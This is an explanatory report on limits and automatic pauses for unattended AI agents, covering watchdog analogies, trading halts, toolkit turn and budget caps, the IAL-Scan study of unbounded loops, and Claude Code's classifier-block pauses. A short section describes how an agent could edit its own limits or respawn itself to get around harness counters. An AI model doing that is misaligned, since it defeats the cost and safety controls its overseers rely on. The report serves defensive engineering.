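Automatic restarts can also hide a fault. Ganssle describes a product with several thousand units in use that seemed to get slower over time. A wiring fault was crashing the software up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog was restarting it so smoothly that customers noticed only the delay. A harness should count its restarts and show the number to someone.

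### Windowed watchdogs and per-task check-ins

A watchdog can detect a hang only if the hang stops the signal that resets it. Programmers sometimes put the reset in an interrupt routine, a short piece of code that the processor runs whenever a clock ticks or a device needs attention. Ganssle advises against this because interrupts can keep working, and so keep resetting the watchdog, after the main program has hung. An agent's harness has the same flaw if a background thread keeps sending a heartbeat every ten seconds while the main loop is stuck on a model call.

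A windowed watchdog also treats a signal that comes too early as a fault. In one chip that Ganssle describes, the program must reset the timer during the last quarter of the timeout period, and doing so earlier restarts the processor. Crashed code is unlikely to hit that window by chance. Microchip's *WWDT*, which documents another such timer, lists timeouts from one millisecond to 256 seconds and windows from 12.5% to 100% of the timeout period. At 100%, no signal is too early, so the timer works like an ordinary watchdog.

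For programs with several tasks, Ganssle recommends that each task add one to its own counter whenever it runs. A supervising task regularly compares the counters with a minimum and a maximum, and resets the watchdog only if all of them are in range. It then sets the counters to zero. If the supervisor runs once a second, for example, a task that should run every 50 milliseconds will have a count of about 20. If the count is zero, the task has probably stopped running, and if it is 400, the task is probably running far too often.

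Ganssle suggests setting limits for less regular tasks by running the full test suite for a day or a week, recording the lowest and highest counts, and adding a margin. Tasks that run only once an hour need a separate, much longer timeout. In Compliance's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* describes a further development, the challenge-response watchdog, which sends the processor a question and must receive the right answer in time.

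A developer could set similar ranges for an agent's model calls, tool calls and saved files. Fifty tool calls a minute from an agent that normally makes six would justify a pause. The ranges would have to be wide, though, since an agent may read forty files in one minute and wait for a single test in the next. Ganssle also notes that no watchdog detects corrupt data unless it visibly disrupts the program. A watchdog would probably also miss an agent that has misunderstood its task but works at its usual pace.

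### Vigilance devices on trains

Railways use timers to monitor train drivers. A dead-man's pedal applies the brakes when the driver stops holding it down. A vigilance alerter sounds an alarm when the driver hasn't touched the controls for a while, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

American rules set the alerter's interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the train's speed in miles per hour, with a tolerance of ten seconds. That gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train travels two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the rule effectively limits how far it can go without a response from the driver. A presence timer for an agent could likewise depend on how much the agent has done since the last review, because ten minutes of reading files matters less than ten minutes of sending emails.

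The pedal can fail if something other than an alert driver holds it down. On 31 January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls. The inquiry found that the weight of his legs kept the pedal in position, so the brakes never came on. The train entered a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six passengers. The Canadian inquiry into the 1986 collision at Hinton, Alberta, which killed 23 people, heard that some crews put a heavy object on the pedal because holding it down was tiring. It couldn't establish whether anyone had done so on that train.

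An alerter is harder to defeat because it requires a fresh action each time, but an engineer may be able to perform that action without paying attention. After two freight trains collided at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in August 1990, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that one of the engineers had probably been briefly asleep or distracted. It thought he could have cancelled the alerter by reflex while asleep, though it inferred this from the accident and nobody saw him do it.

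A supervisor who clicks "continue" every hour could easily develop the same habit. The click would show that someone was at the keyboard, but not that they had read the agent's work. One advantage of the alerter is that an unanswered alarm stops the train, which is usually safe.

### Trading halts

Markets are a closer parallel to AI agents in one respect, because trading programs can do great damage while running at full speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Other traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster, so a limit tied to volume gave little protection against runaway selling.

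The joint staff report of the two US market regulators found that the price of these contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though prices might have recovered without it.

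The pause covered only the futures. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The market-wide halt did not trigger because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Pausing one agent could leave a similar gap if that agent has already started other agents or scheduled jobs that keep running.

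Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no effective automatic stop when its order system went wrong on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and a signal meant for the new software activated old code on the eighth. That code kept sending orders to the market. A counter had once stopped it when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the system and hadn't retested the old code.

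In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block new orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those too.

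The Knight case is the one of these that applies most directly to AI agents. The old code had lost its effective bound, like the search loop that Hou and colleagues found in bisheng, and Knight's account limit was displayed on a screen but did not stop orders. A spending limit that only sends an email at three in the morning likewise does not stop an unattended agent.

China's experience in January 2016 suggests that a halt can also make things worse. New rules stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rules. On 7 January it hit the 5% limit within about 15 minutes. When trading resumed, the index reached 7% within a minute or two, and the market closed for the day before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rules that evening.

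The usual explanation is the "magnet effect", which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled in 1994. Traders who expect a halt sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell during it. That pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely. China's regulator acknowledged such an effect when it suspended the rules. But prices were already falling for other reasons, so we can't tell from those two days how much of the fall the rules caused.

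In the US, by contrast, shares fell far enough to trigger 15-minute halts on four days in March 2020, but the market did not reach the next threshold on any of them. An industry working group that studied those days found no significant magnet effect. The American thresholds were 7% and 13%, a gap of six percentage points, compared with two in China.

The market argument doesn't apply directly to a single agent with its own budget, because no other agent can spend the money first. It could apply to agents that share a budget. If each can see that the money is running out, each has a reason to start its expensive calls before the others do, and the group may reach the limit sooner. Giving each agent its own budget would remove that reason.

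## Hard limits on turns, tokens, money and time, and how often agent code applies them

Knight Capital's old trading code kept running because engineers had moved the counter that used to stop it. Toolkits for building AI agents include similar counters that can cap an agent's turns, tool calls, tokens or running time. Only some are on by default, and two counters with similar names can count different things, so a developer can set a limit and still leave the agent able to run all night. Hou and colleagues, who found the unbounded search loop in bisheng, checked 6,549 projects for similar loops and confirmed 68.

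### Limits on turns and steps

The simplest hard limit is a cap on turns. According to *Running agents*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit for programmers), the program raises an error if the agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. The developer can instead have it return a prepared answer, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish in time. Tessl, which republishes the toolkit's interface, lists a default of 10 turns for version 0.6.0. A coding agent could easily use 10 turns reading files.

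CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents, has a default limit of 20 iterations according to CrewAI's *Agents* and 25 according to its *Customize Agents*, so it's safest to set the number explicitly. An agent that reaches the limit has to give its best answer, which may look like the answer of an agent that finished. This is another reason for the harness to record why each run stopped.

CrewAI also has a planning stage, which is off by default. A developer who turns it on can cap the number of planning attempts, but without a cap the agent "will try until ready". Unless another limit covers that stage, the model's output determines when planning ends.

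A developer's limit may also not apply to every loop inside a toolkit. In PraisonAI, some internal loops used to have fixed limits of 5, 10, 20 or 50 iterations, regardless of the developer's setting. A run could therefore stop too early, or continue for as many as 50 iterations when the developer had asked for 5. The developer's setting now controls every internal loop.

LangGraph, a toolkit from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of connected steps. Its "recursion limit" caps the number of steps in a run, and it raises an error if the run reaches that limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives the example of an endless loop in which two steps each lead to the other. A complex graph can also reach the default limit in normal use, and LangChain then advises increasing the limit. Both cases produce the same error, so the developer has to work out whether the agent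 was stuck in a loop or just needed more steps.

In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer called nirgi reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a LangGraph step limit of 50. Another user explained from the source code that a model call takes one step, and so does a round of tool calls, even if the agent makes several calls in parallel during that round. The run therefore used only about 34 steps.

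The same answer gives a formula for how many model calls fit under the limit. An agent that makes *N* model calls normally has *N* − 1 rounds of tool calls between them, and the start takes one more step, which makes 2*N* in total. Developers can also add hooks, which are pieces of their own code that run at set points, and some kinds of hook take a step each. If *H* of these run with every model call and *B* run once per run, a limit of *R* steps allows

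N ≤ (R − B) / (H + 2)

With a limit of 50 steps and no such hooks, the agent can make 25 model calls. If the developer adds one hook before each model call and one after it, perhaps for logging, the same limit allows only 12. A single step can also include any number of parallel tool calls. The forum answer therefore recommends limiting model calls and tool calls directly, for instance to 15 and 60, and raising the step limit to 200 as protection against bugs.

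LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* can limit model calls per run or per thread (a conversation that may continue over several runs), but both limits are off by default. With a limit of 100 calls per run, an agent that restarts every hour could make 800 calls in eight hours. A limit of 100 per thread would stop it at 100 calls in total, as long as the restarts continue the same thread.

The equivalent limit on tool calls doesn't necessarily stop the run. LangChain's default setting is "continue", which blocks calls over the limit but lets the agent carry on, according to the source code republished by Supermodel Tools. If the model kept requesting a blocked tool, each request would still cost money, so this limit needs a limit on model calls alongside it.

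| Limit | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, turns | 10 | An error, or an answer that the developer prepared |
| CrewAI, iterations | 20 or 25 | The agent gives its best answer |
| LangGraph, steps | On, and adjustable | An error |
| LangChain, model calls | Off | The run ends |
| LangChain, tool calls | Off | Further calls fail, but the run continues |

Developers using AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for conversations between several agents, choose from a list of stopping conditions. Some stop the agents after a set number of messages, tokens or seconds. Another stops them when a certain word, such as "TERMINATE", appears in a message, but this isn't an effective limit because the model may never produce the word. AG2's *Ending a chat*, which documents a related toolkit, lists seven ways for a conversation to end. One requires a person to type "exit",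 so it doesn't work when nobody is present.

Software can also calculate a separate turn cap for each task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes software that manages coding agents and gives them more turns for harder tasks. The software also gives a fast model more turns than a slow one with the same time limit. Developers can override the calculation if they know from experience how many turns a type of task needs.

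### Why a turn limit does not cap the bill

Narrative's *Max Iterations Exceeded* describes an iteration limit as a safety net and a "cost ceiling". It limits the total cost only if the cost per turn is also capped, because turns get more expensive as a run goes on. The harness normally resends the whole conversation each turn, so the model has to process the earlier messages again.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list for applications built on language models, up from tenth in 2025. The term means that an application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses. According to the entry, as quoted by the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media, the cost of a turn can rise from roughly $0.001 on the first to about $0.50 by the hundredth. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the conversation would have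 grown from about 330 tokens to 167,000.

OWASP's figures give only the two ends. If the first turn costs *a* and each turn costs *g* more than the one before, *n* turns cost

n·a + g·n(n − 1)/2

For large *n*, the second term dominates, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the bill. With OWASP's figures, *a* is $0.001 and *g* is about $0.005.

| Turn limit | Cost of the last turn | Cost of the run |
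|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.05 | $0.24 |
| 50 | $0.25 | $6.22 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $25.05 |
| 200 | $1.00 | $100.50 |

A developer extrapolating from a few ten-turn runs might reasonably expect a hundred turns to cost about $2.40, less than a tenth of the cost calculated here. Real bills may grow more slowly because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which makes *g* smaller. Summarizing the conversation when it gets too long also helps, though each turn may already be expensive by then.

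When a conversation no longer fits in the model's input, CrewAI summarizes it by default. If the developer turns this off, the agent stops with an error instead, which works as a crude limit on the tokens per turn. CrewAI suggests this setting for jobs like legal review, where a summary might lose an important detail.

A single turn can be expensive too. SC Media also reports on an attack described in a blog post by Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint. The attacker adds an innocent-looking instruction to a question, asking the model to first examine its reasoning from every possible angle. The model then generates far more reasoning than the question needs. A cap on the length of each reply would prevent this, but even a limit of one turn would not. The cap also gives the maximum cost per call, which is needed to calculate how far an agent can overshoot its budget.

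### Limits on tokens and money

A developer has to count tokens or dollars to cap the bill. AutoGen's token limit relies on agents to report their own usage in their messages, so an agent that doesn't report any could go well past the limit. Counting is more reliable at a gateway, a server that passes requests from the agent to the model's provider.

Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* is a tutorial for such a gateway. Each engineer on a team gets a virtual key, a credential that works only through the gateway. The administrator then gives each key two monthly limits:

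- At $300, the gateway sends an email and a notification to the account's administrators, and requests continue as normal.
- At $400, it alerts them again and blocks the key until the next month, unless an administrator raises or removes the limit.

The $300 alert is a soft limit, and it is useful only if someone has time to respond. If an agent makes one model call a minute at $0.50 each, the remaining $100 lasts three hours and 20 minutes. An administrator who gets the email at three in the morning would probably not respond in time. If many agents share the key and together make 500 such calls a minute, the $100 lasts 24 seconds.

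A company also has to decide who should respond to an alert. Singh points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills, and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. An alert sent to both could easily go unanswered if each thinks it is the other's job.

A monthly limit is also very loose for a single run. The overnight coding agent could spend its programmer's whole $400 on the first of the month, and the programmer would arrive to find their own key blocked. It makes sense to set a smaller limit for each run within the monthly one. Fastly advises setting the hard stop at a number for which the administrator is "willing to interrupt someone", which involves much the same trade-off as weighing the harm of a false stop.

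Soft limits can also warn the agent's own software. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a LangGraph agent can track the steps it has left. The developer writes a rule that ends the run when few remain, so the agent returns its results instead of an error. This is more dependable than asking the model to wrap up, since the model might ignore the request.

### Request rates and time limits

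Fastly's tutorial adds a rate limit of 500 requests a minute to each key, to stop cases such as an agent that starts many others across a large codebase. It recommends setting the limit above anything normal work produces, so a slow loop would never reach it. An agent that makes one $0.50 call a minute uses 0.2% of the permitted rate but spends $400 in 13 hours and 20 minutes. OWASP makes the same point about growing conversations, where each request is small enough to pass but the total can reach hundreds of dollars.

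CrewAI has no rate limit by default. One of its examples sets a limit of 10 requests a minute, which would still allow 4,800 requests in eight hours. The setting is mainly meant to keep the agent within the provider's rate limits. Fastly can also limit tokens per minute, which suits work where a few requests use many tokens.

Time limits can apply to a single tool call or to the whole run. In OpenAI's toolkit, a tool call that times out raises an error only if the developer has chosen that behavior for the tool, so a timeout doesn't always end the run. Limiting each call also doesn't limit the total, as NEAR's thrusters showed.

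CrewAI can limit the total time for a task, but doesn't by default. Its example for a coding agent sets a five-minute limit. AutoGen can also stop after a set time, but it checks its stopping conditions only once per response, even if the agent produces several messages along the way. If a tool hangs mid-response, AutoGen doesn't reach the check. The forum answer to nirgi includes a home-made 30-second deadline for LangChain with the same weakness, because the code checks the deadline just before each model call.

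A timeout enforced from outside avoids that problem. AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows*, part of Amazon's guidance for cloud customers, suggests setting one on the external function the agent calls. The developer should allow for the longest acceptable running time plus unusual delays, such as a server starting up, and may round up to avoid unnecessary stops. AWS also recommends time limits for the whole workflow and for sessions waiting for a user's reply.

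Another outside limit is the lifetime of the sandbox, the isolated machine or container in which an agent runs its commands. When time runs out, the host shuts down the sandbox and every program in it, including a hung test. A harness that runs elsewhere needs its own limit, because it may keep calling the model after the sandbox is gone, and the model may respond to each error by trying another command. Shutting down the sandbox also doesn't stop a cloud server that the agent rented earlier.

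### Stopping calls to a failing service

Some limits count failures instead of total use. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends an automatic cutoff for every outside service that agents depend on. It warns against retrying without one, because retries put more load on a service that is already struggling. In its example, the cutoff triggers when half of the calls in a 60-second window fail, or after five timeouts in a row. The system then tries the service every 30 seconds to check whether it has recovered. AWS suggests storing the result where all agents can read it, so that each agent doesn't have to discover the fault itself.

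This circuit breaker probably wouldn't help the coding agent whose login server is down. The agent's test runner works and returns a list of failed tests, so the harness counts each call as a success. This kind of cutoff only detects failing tools, so a progress check is needed to catch successful calls that get the agent no nearer to its goal.

### Sub-agents and shared budgets

Many agents can delegate work to other agents, called sub-agents, and a limit on each agent does little to control the total. If every agent has a limit of 20 turns and can start up to five sub-agents, down to three levels below the first agent, there could be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, taking up to 3,120 turns in total.

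A limit on depth alone is no better, because it doesn't cap the total number of runs. Bubble, a platform for building web applications without code, by default lets automated workflows start one another to a depth of 10. In an example from its manual, one workflow schedules another for each of 1,000 items on a list. All 1,000 run, because the same workflow started them and each has a depth of only 1. An agent could likewise stay within a depth limit while starting a sub-agent for every file in a folder.

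The reliable solution is for the whole tree of agents to draw on one budget. One way is for each agent to fund its sub-agents from its own share. An agent with $10 might keep $4 and give $2 to each of three sub-agents, which can divide their $2 with sub-agents of their own. Total spending can't exceed $10, however many agents there are, as long as each stays within its share. However, one sub-agent may run out of money while another has plenty left.

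The other way is a common pool, from which each agent reserves money before it makes a call. No money gets stuck with an agent that doesn't need it, but one busy sub-agent can use up everyone's budget, and agents that can see the pool shrinking may have a reason to spend early. Fastly's gateway is effectively a common pool if all the sub-agents use the same engineer's key, because the $400 limit then covers their combined spending and the engineer's own.

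In OpenAI's toolkit, when one agent hands the conversation over to another, the same loop continues under the same turn limit. Developers can also make an agent available as a tool that another agent calls. Hou and colleagues warn that a turn limit inside such a nested call doesn't cover a loop outside it. For example, if an outer agent rejects every draft and asks for a new one, each draft may take no more than 10 turns while the number of drafts keeps growing.

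### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

The turn limits in these toolkits usually run in the same program as the agent's loop, so an agent with access to a command line might be able to edit the settings or start a second copy of itself with a new count. Even an agent with no hostile intent might respond to an error about a limit by raising the limit, as an ordinary part of fixing the problem, particularly as the toolkit's own documentation may suggest it.

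A gateway is harder to get around because it runs on another machine. With Fastly's gateway, only someone with the account's highest level of access can use the controls, and the agent never needs the provider's real key. The agent's computer must contain no working provider key, because even one left in an old settings file would let the agent's requests bypass the gateway.

Even a secure gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. Blocking model calls stops the agent from choosing new actions, but any script it has started and any cloud server it has rented keep running. The host can kill the script, and the cloud provider can put a time limit on the server. A turn limit in the harness is still useful because it can stop the agent between actions and return a result, while a gateway block makes the next model call fail.

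### How Hou and colleagues looked for missing limits

Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a path through the code can repeatedly trigger model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps without an effective limit. Such a loop may well end every time the code runs.

They wrote a program called IAL-Scan that looks for these loops by static analysis, which means reading code without running it. It works as follows:

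1. It reads a project's Python files and records the parts that matter, including loops, model and tool calls, data that grows with each pass, exits and limits. It uses the same form of record for eight toolkits, among them LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and OpenAI's.
2. It joins these parts into a graph that shows which can lead to which. This includes connections that a toolkit creates behind the scenes. In LangGraph, for example, two arrows can make a loop without any loop command in the code.
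3. It searches the graph for cycles. It keeps those that an agent can actually reach and that contain expensive calls or growing data, and discards harmless kinds, such as a loop that reads through pages of results.
4. It works out what decides whether each cycle continues. This might be a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or some outside condition.
5. It checks whether the cycle has an effective bound.

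A language model, GPT-5.5, then filters out the remaining cases that seem to be false alarms. It can only remove cases, and must base each removal on the code.

The researchers ran this on 6,549 projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They included only applications with at least one star (a user's bookmark), and excluded tutorials and the toolkits themselves. IAL-Scan found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74. Two of the researchers then independently read the code for each. They agreed on 94.6%, settled the rest by discussion, and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects.

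| Type of loop | Confirmed cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error, with no limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls, with no limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents, with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent, with no limit | 7 | 2 |
| Loops through delegation, evaluation or repeated runs | 5 | 4 |

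LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 loops. Hou and colleagues don't say how many of the projects used each toolkit, so this doesn't show that these two are riskier than others. The researchers judged that 65 of the loops could run up large bills and tie up the model service, and that 19 could also fill the model's input with an ever longer conversation.

Each of the six false alarms was a real loop with a working limit that the program did not detect. In one project, the limit was a toolkit's default of three iterations, and in another it was a counter outside the loop. A person reading the code quickly could easily make the same mistake.

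### An unlimited retry, step by step

One of the confirmed cases is in a template for a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the chip company. The code handles the possibility that the model returns an empty reply:

1. The code enters a loop with no condition for ending.
2. It gives the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, and waits for a reply.
3. If the reply contains a tool call or some text, the code returns it and leaves the loop.
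4. If the reply has neither, the code adds a message to the conversation, telling the model to respond with real output.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the longer conversation.

This is a sensible way to deal with one empty reply. But if something makes the model return empty replies every time, the code keeps sending requests, each one billed and slightly longer than the last. A limit of three attempts, followed by an error, would fix this.

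The code has the usual form of a single step in a LangGraph agent. If it runs as one, LangGraph's step limit won't stop the retries, because they all happen inside that step and don't increase the count. A developer could set the step limit to 50, see it work in a test, and still have an unlimited loop. A working limit has to be in the retry code or somewhere that counts every model call, such as a gateway.

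In another case, code in a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and tries to convert the reply into a form that the rest of the program can use. The code asks again if the conversion fails or if a later check rejects the plan. There is no cap on the attempts, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake will keep the loop going. The code also ignores the conversion errors, so there may be little in the logs to explain the bill.

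### What the 68 cases can and cannot tell us

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those that Hou and colleagues examined, but that isn't an estimate of how many agents lack an effective bound, because the search covered only Python code and eight toolkits, and the program has trouble with custom designs, such as a project's own scheduler. The count also excludes loops in which an agent stays busy without making progress but the code has no visible flaw.

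Nobody knows how many cases IAL-Scan missed. The researchers compared it with two simpler methods, OpenAI's Codex coding agent and a language model that read the files one at a time. They checked 239 places that only these methods had flagged and found seven more real loops. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan already had a candidate, so it doesn't measure what IAL-Scan missed in the other 6,285.

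The language-model filter also adds some uncertainty. When the researchers reran it twice on the same 340 candidates, it dropped four of the confirmed cases in the first rerun and eight in the second, so the original run may have dropped some real cases too.

"Confirmed" here means that the researchers read the code and agreed that no strong limit covered the loop. They don't report that any of the projects' developers confirmed the findings, or that they measured any of these loops running out of control. Some of the loops may never run out of control in practice. The bills and overloaded services in the paper are possible consequences of the code, and evidence of actual losses has to come from incidents.

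The results are better evidence of how limits fail. The toolkits studied already offered ways to stop a loop, but developers had left them out or put them where they didn't cover the repeated path. Hou and colleagues recommend that toolkits apply default budgets to the whole path and warn developers at build time about loops without a limit. Until then, they advise developers to limit the turns in each run, the number and duration of retries, and the size of the conversation.

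A developer could also ask a coding agent to look for missing limits, but it may not find them all. Given three minutes per project, Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops and raised 140 alerts in total. It ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264 projects.

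## Automatic pauses for silence, repetition and an absent person

A turn limit high enough for a difficult job lets a stuck agent run for just as long. Developers therefore also use automatic pauses for when an agent stops producing output, keeps making the same call, or keeps attempting actions that a safety check refuses. Some products also pause when the user has left. Each trigger relies on something easy to measure, such as new text on a screen, which is often an imperfect guide to what the developer wants to know.

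### Silence

AgentCore, Amazon's service for hosting agents, runs each session on its own virtual machine and by default shuts the machine down after 15 idle minutes. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, every new request to the session restarts this countdown. A second countdown limits the machine's total lifetime to eight hours by default, and nothing restarts it. AWS suggests an idle limit of 5 minutes for development, 10 to 15 for chat and 30 for batch jobs. After either countdown ends, the session can continue on a new machine.

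AWS offers these settings mainly to save computing resources. They are a poor test of whether an agent is healthy, because a program that sends a pointless request every ten minutes would keep the machine running until the eight-hour limit.

A timer that monitors the agent's output can make the opposite mistake and stop a compiler that runs for a long time without printing anything. Processor activity would usually show that the compiler is working, but Hong's measurements suggest that this activity wouldn't distinguish a hung agent from one that is waiting for the model. A harness can avoid some of these errors by giving each command and each model call its own time limit, and running a short silence timer only when neither is in progress.

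Screen output can also make an idle agent look busy. *The Prompt Watchdog*, an article by GenBrain AI, which sells software for running teams of agents, describes a program that reads each agent's terminal every 15 seconds. The terminal shows token counts and timers that can keep changing while the agent waits for input, which would keep restarting the silence timer if they counted as activity. The program therefore compares only the line where a user would type. But it also counts the agent as working if a word like "Thinking" or "Running" appears in the last ten lines, so it would probably not detect a command that hung with "Running" on the screen.

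This program tells a silent agent to carry on instead of stopping it. It sends the first message after 5 minutes of idleness, the second after another 15, and the third after another 45. If three messages don't help, it notifies a person, so an agent with a broken tool could sit idle for more than an hour before anyone hears about it.

An agent may also be silent because it has finished. Another AWS setting treats a session as complete and ready for evaluation after a chosen period of inactivity, from one minute to one day. A hung session would presumably count as complete too.

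*Task Watchdogs*, the manual for Paperclip, a tool that manages agents, describes separate checks for silent agents and stopped tasks. A timer automatically checks each running agent for silence. The user can also appoint a second agent that starts when all work on a task has stopped, checks whether the work is done, and restarts it if not. The second agent can't approve spending, and it reviews each stopped state only once so that it doesn't keep reporting the same stop.

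### Repetition

In 2025 a group at UC Berkeley published MAST, a list of 14 ways that teams of agents fail, based on more than 1,600 records of runs with seven toolkits. According to Meiklejohn's (2026) summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, repeating a step was the most common failure, at 15.7%, and failing to recognize when to stop accounted for 12.4%. Those figures describe older systems, and MAST omits many failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classified failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% were of types not in MAST.

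The simplest detector flags a step that repeats an earlier call and gets the same result, which is how *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop. Its detector ignores formatting differences between calls and compares each step with every earlier step in the run. Averaged over six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. This doesn't prove that looping causes failure, since a hard task could cause both.

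Loops are more common when the harness summarizes the agent's history. On tasks that require many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. When the researchers removed the record of the latest call from each of 300 histories, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. An overnight agent may therefore become more likely to loop as the run gets longer and the harness summarizes more of it.

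Products usually wait for several repeats before they act. According to Chen and colleagues, the coding agent OpenHands counts as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for correcting coding agents, lists three or more identical or similar calls in a row as a sign of an infinite loop.

Even a third repeat may be harmless. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted the runs in which an agent took the same action in the same situation at least three times, and then how many of those runs failed. The rest succeeded despite the repetition:

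| Task set | Runs | Runs with repetition | Of those, successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 134 | 44 | 14 (32%) |
| MapReader | 100 | 64 | 3 (5%) |
| Cooking | 100 | 51 | 7 (14%) |

A detector that ended every run at the third occurrence would usually have been right on MapReader, but nearly a third of its stops on ALFWorld would have been false. Repetition can be an even weaker sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST's broader definition of repetition and found it in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some tasks require repetition. An agent that checks every minute whether a build has finished will get the same answer many times, so a harness should probably exempt status checks or count them separately.

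A detector can also miss a loop. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a test of how coding agents work, distinguishes duplicate steps from cycles in which an agent alternates between two calls. If the overnight agent keeps making and undoing an edit, running tests after each change, it never makes the same call twice in a row, so a counter of consecutive repeats stays at one. The harness could catch this by saving a fingerprint of the project's files after each turn and counting how often the files return to an earlier state.

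Exact matching also misses repetition with small variations. The agent may search for "login error", then "login failure", then "authentication error", and learn nothing new each time. Test output often includes the running time, so two identical failures can produce different text. The detector has to remove details such as running times before it compares results, or count two calls as the same when they are similar enough.

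Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, argue that fixed rules tend to miss approximate repetition. Their system, ToolPulse, combines rules with measures of how similar recent calls are in meaning and pattern. In one example, an agent ran the same search three times, received a short reminder, and switched to running tests. The researchers compared four kinds of help with no help on 90 bug-fixing tasks, using three models, for a total of 1,350 runs. Short reminders worked best overall. After justified warnings about longer detours, the agents substantively changed their approach in 61.6% to 90.9% of cases, depending on the setting.

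However, they fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. An agent can abandon one failed approach and go straight into another that also fails. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents usually keep working after an error they never recover from, and recommends capping the effort they spend on recovery. For the overnight agent, a progress check could apply this cap by pausing the run after ten edits with no improvement in the failing tests.

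When a harness detects a loop, the evidence favors sending the agent a reminder first. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data, reports that a reminder to summarize and finish appeared 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops continued until the agent reached its limit on calls. The sample is small, but a reminder does little harm if the alarm is false, and the harness can still pause the agent if it keeps repeating itself.

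Blocking repeated calls does little to stop a model from proposing them. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeats and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as without the blocker, and each proposal uses a model call. Training the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop worked better. It reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and cut the average run from 15 steps to fewer than five. The success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, although a larger model trained in the same way improved from 37.7% to 44.8%.

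### Repeated refusals

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews each risky action before it runs, instead of the user having to approve it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then asks the user to approve the action, and auto mode resumes once they do. Users can't change either threshold. The total accumulates throughout the session and resets only when it triggers a pause.

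These thresholds allow for mistakes by the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. Mistakes probably cluster, though, because an agent will often try something similar after an ordinary deployment is blocked. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of these pauses are likely false alarms.

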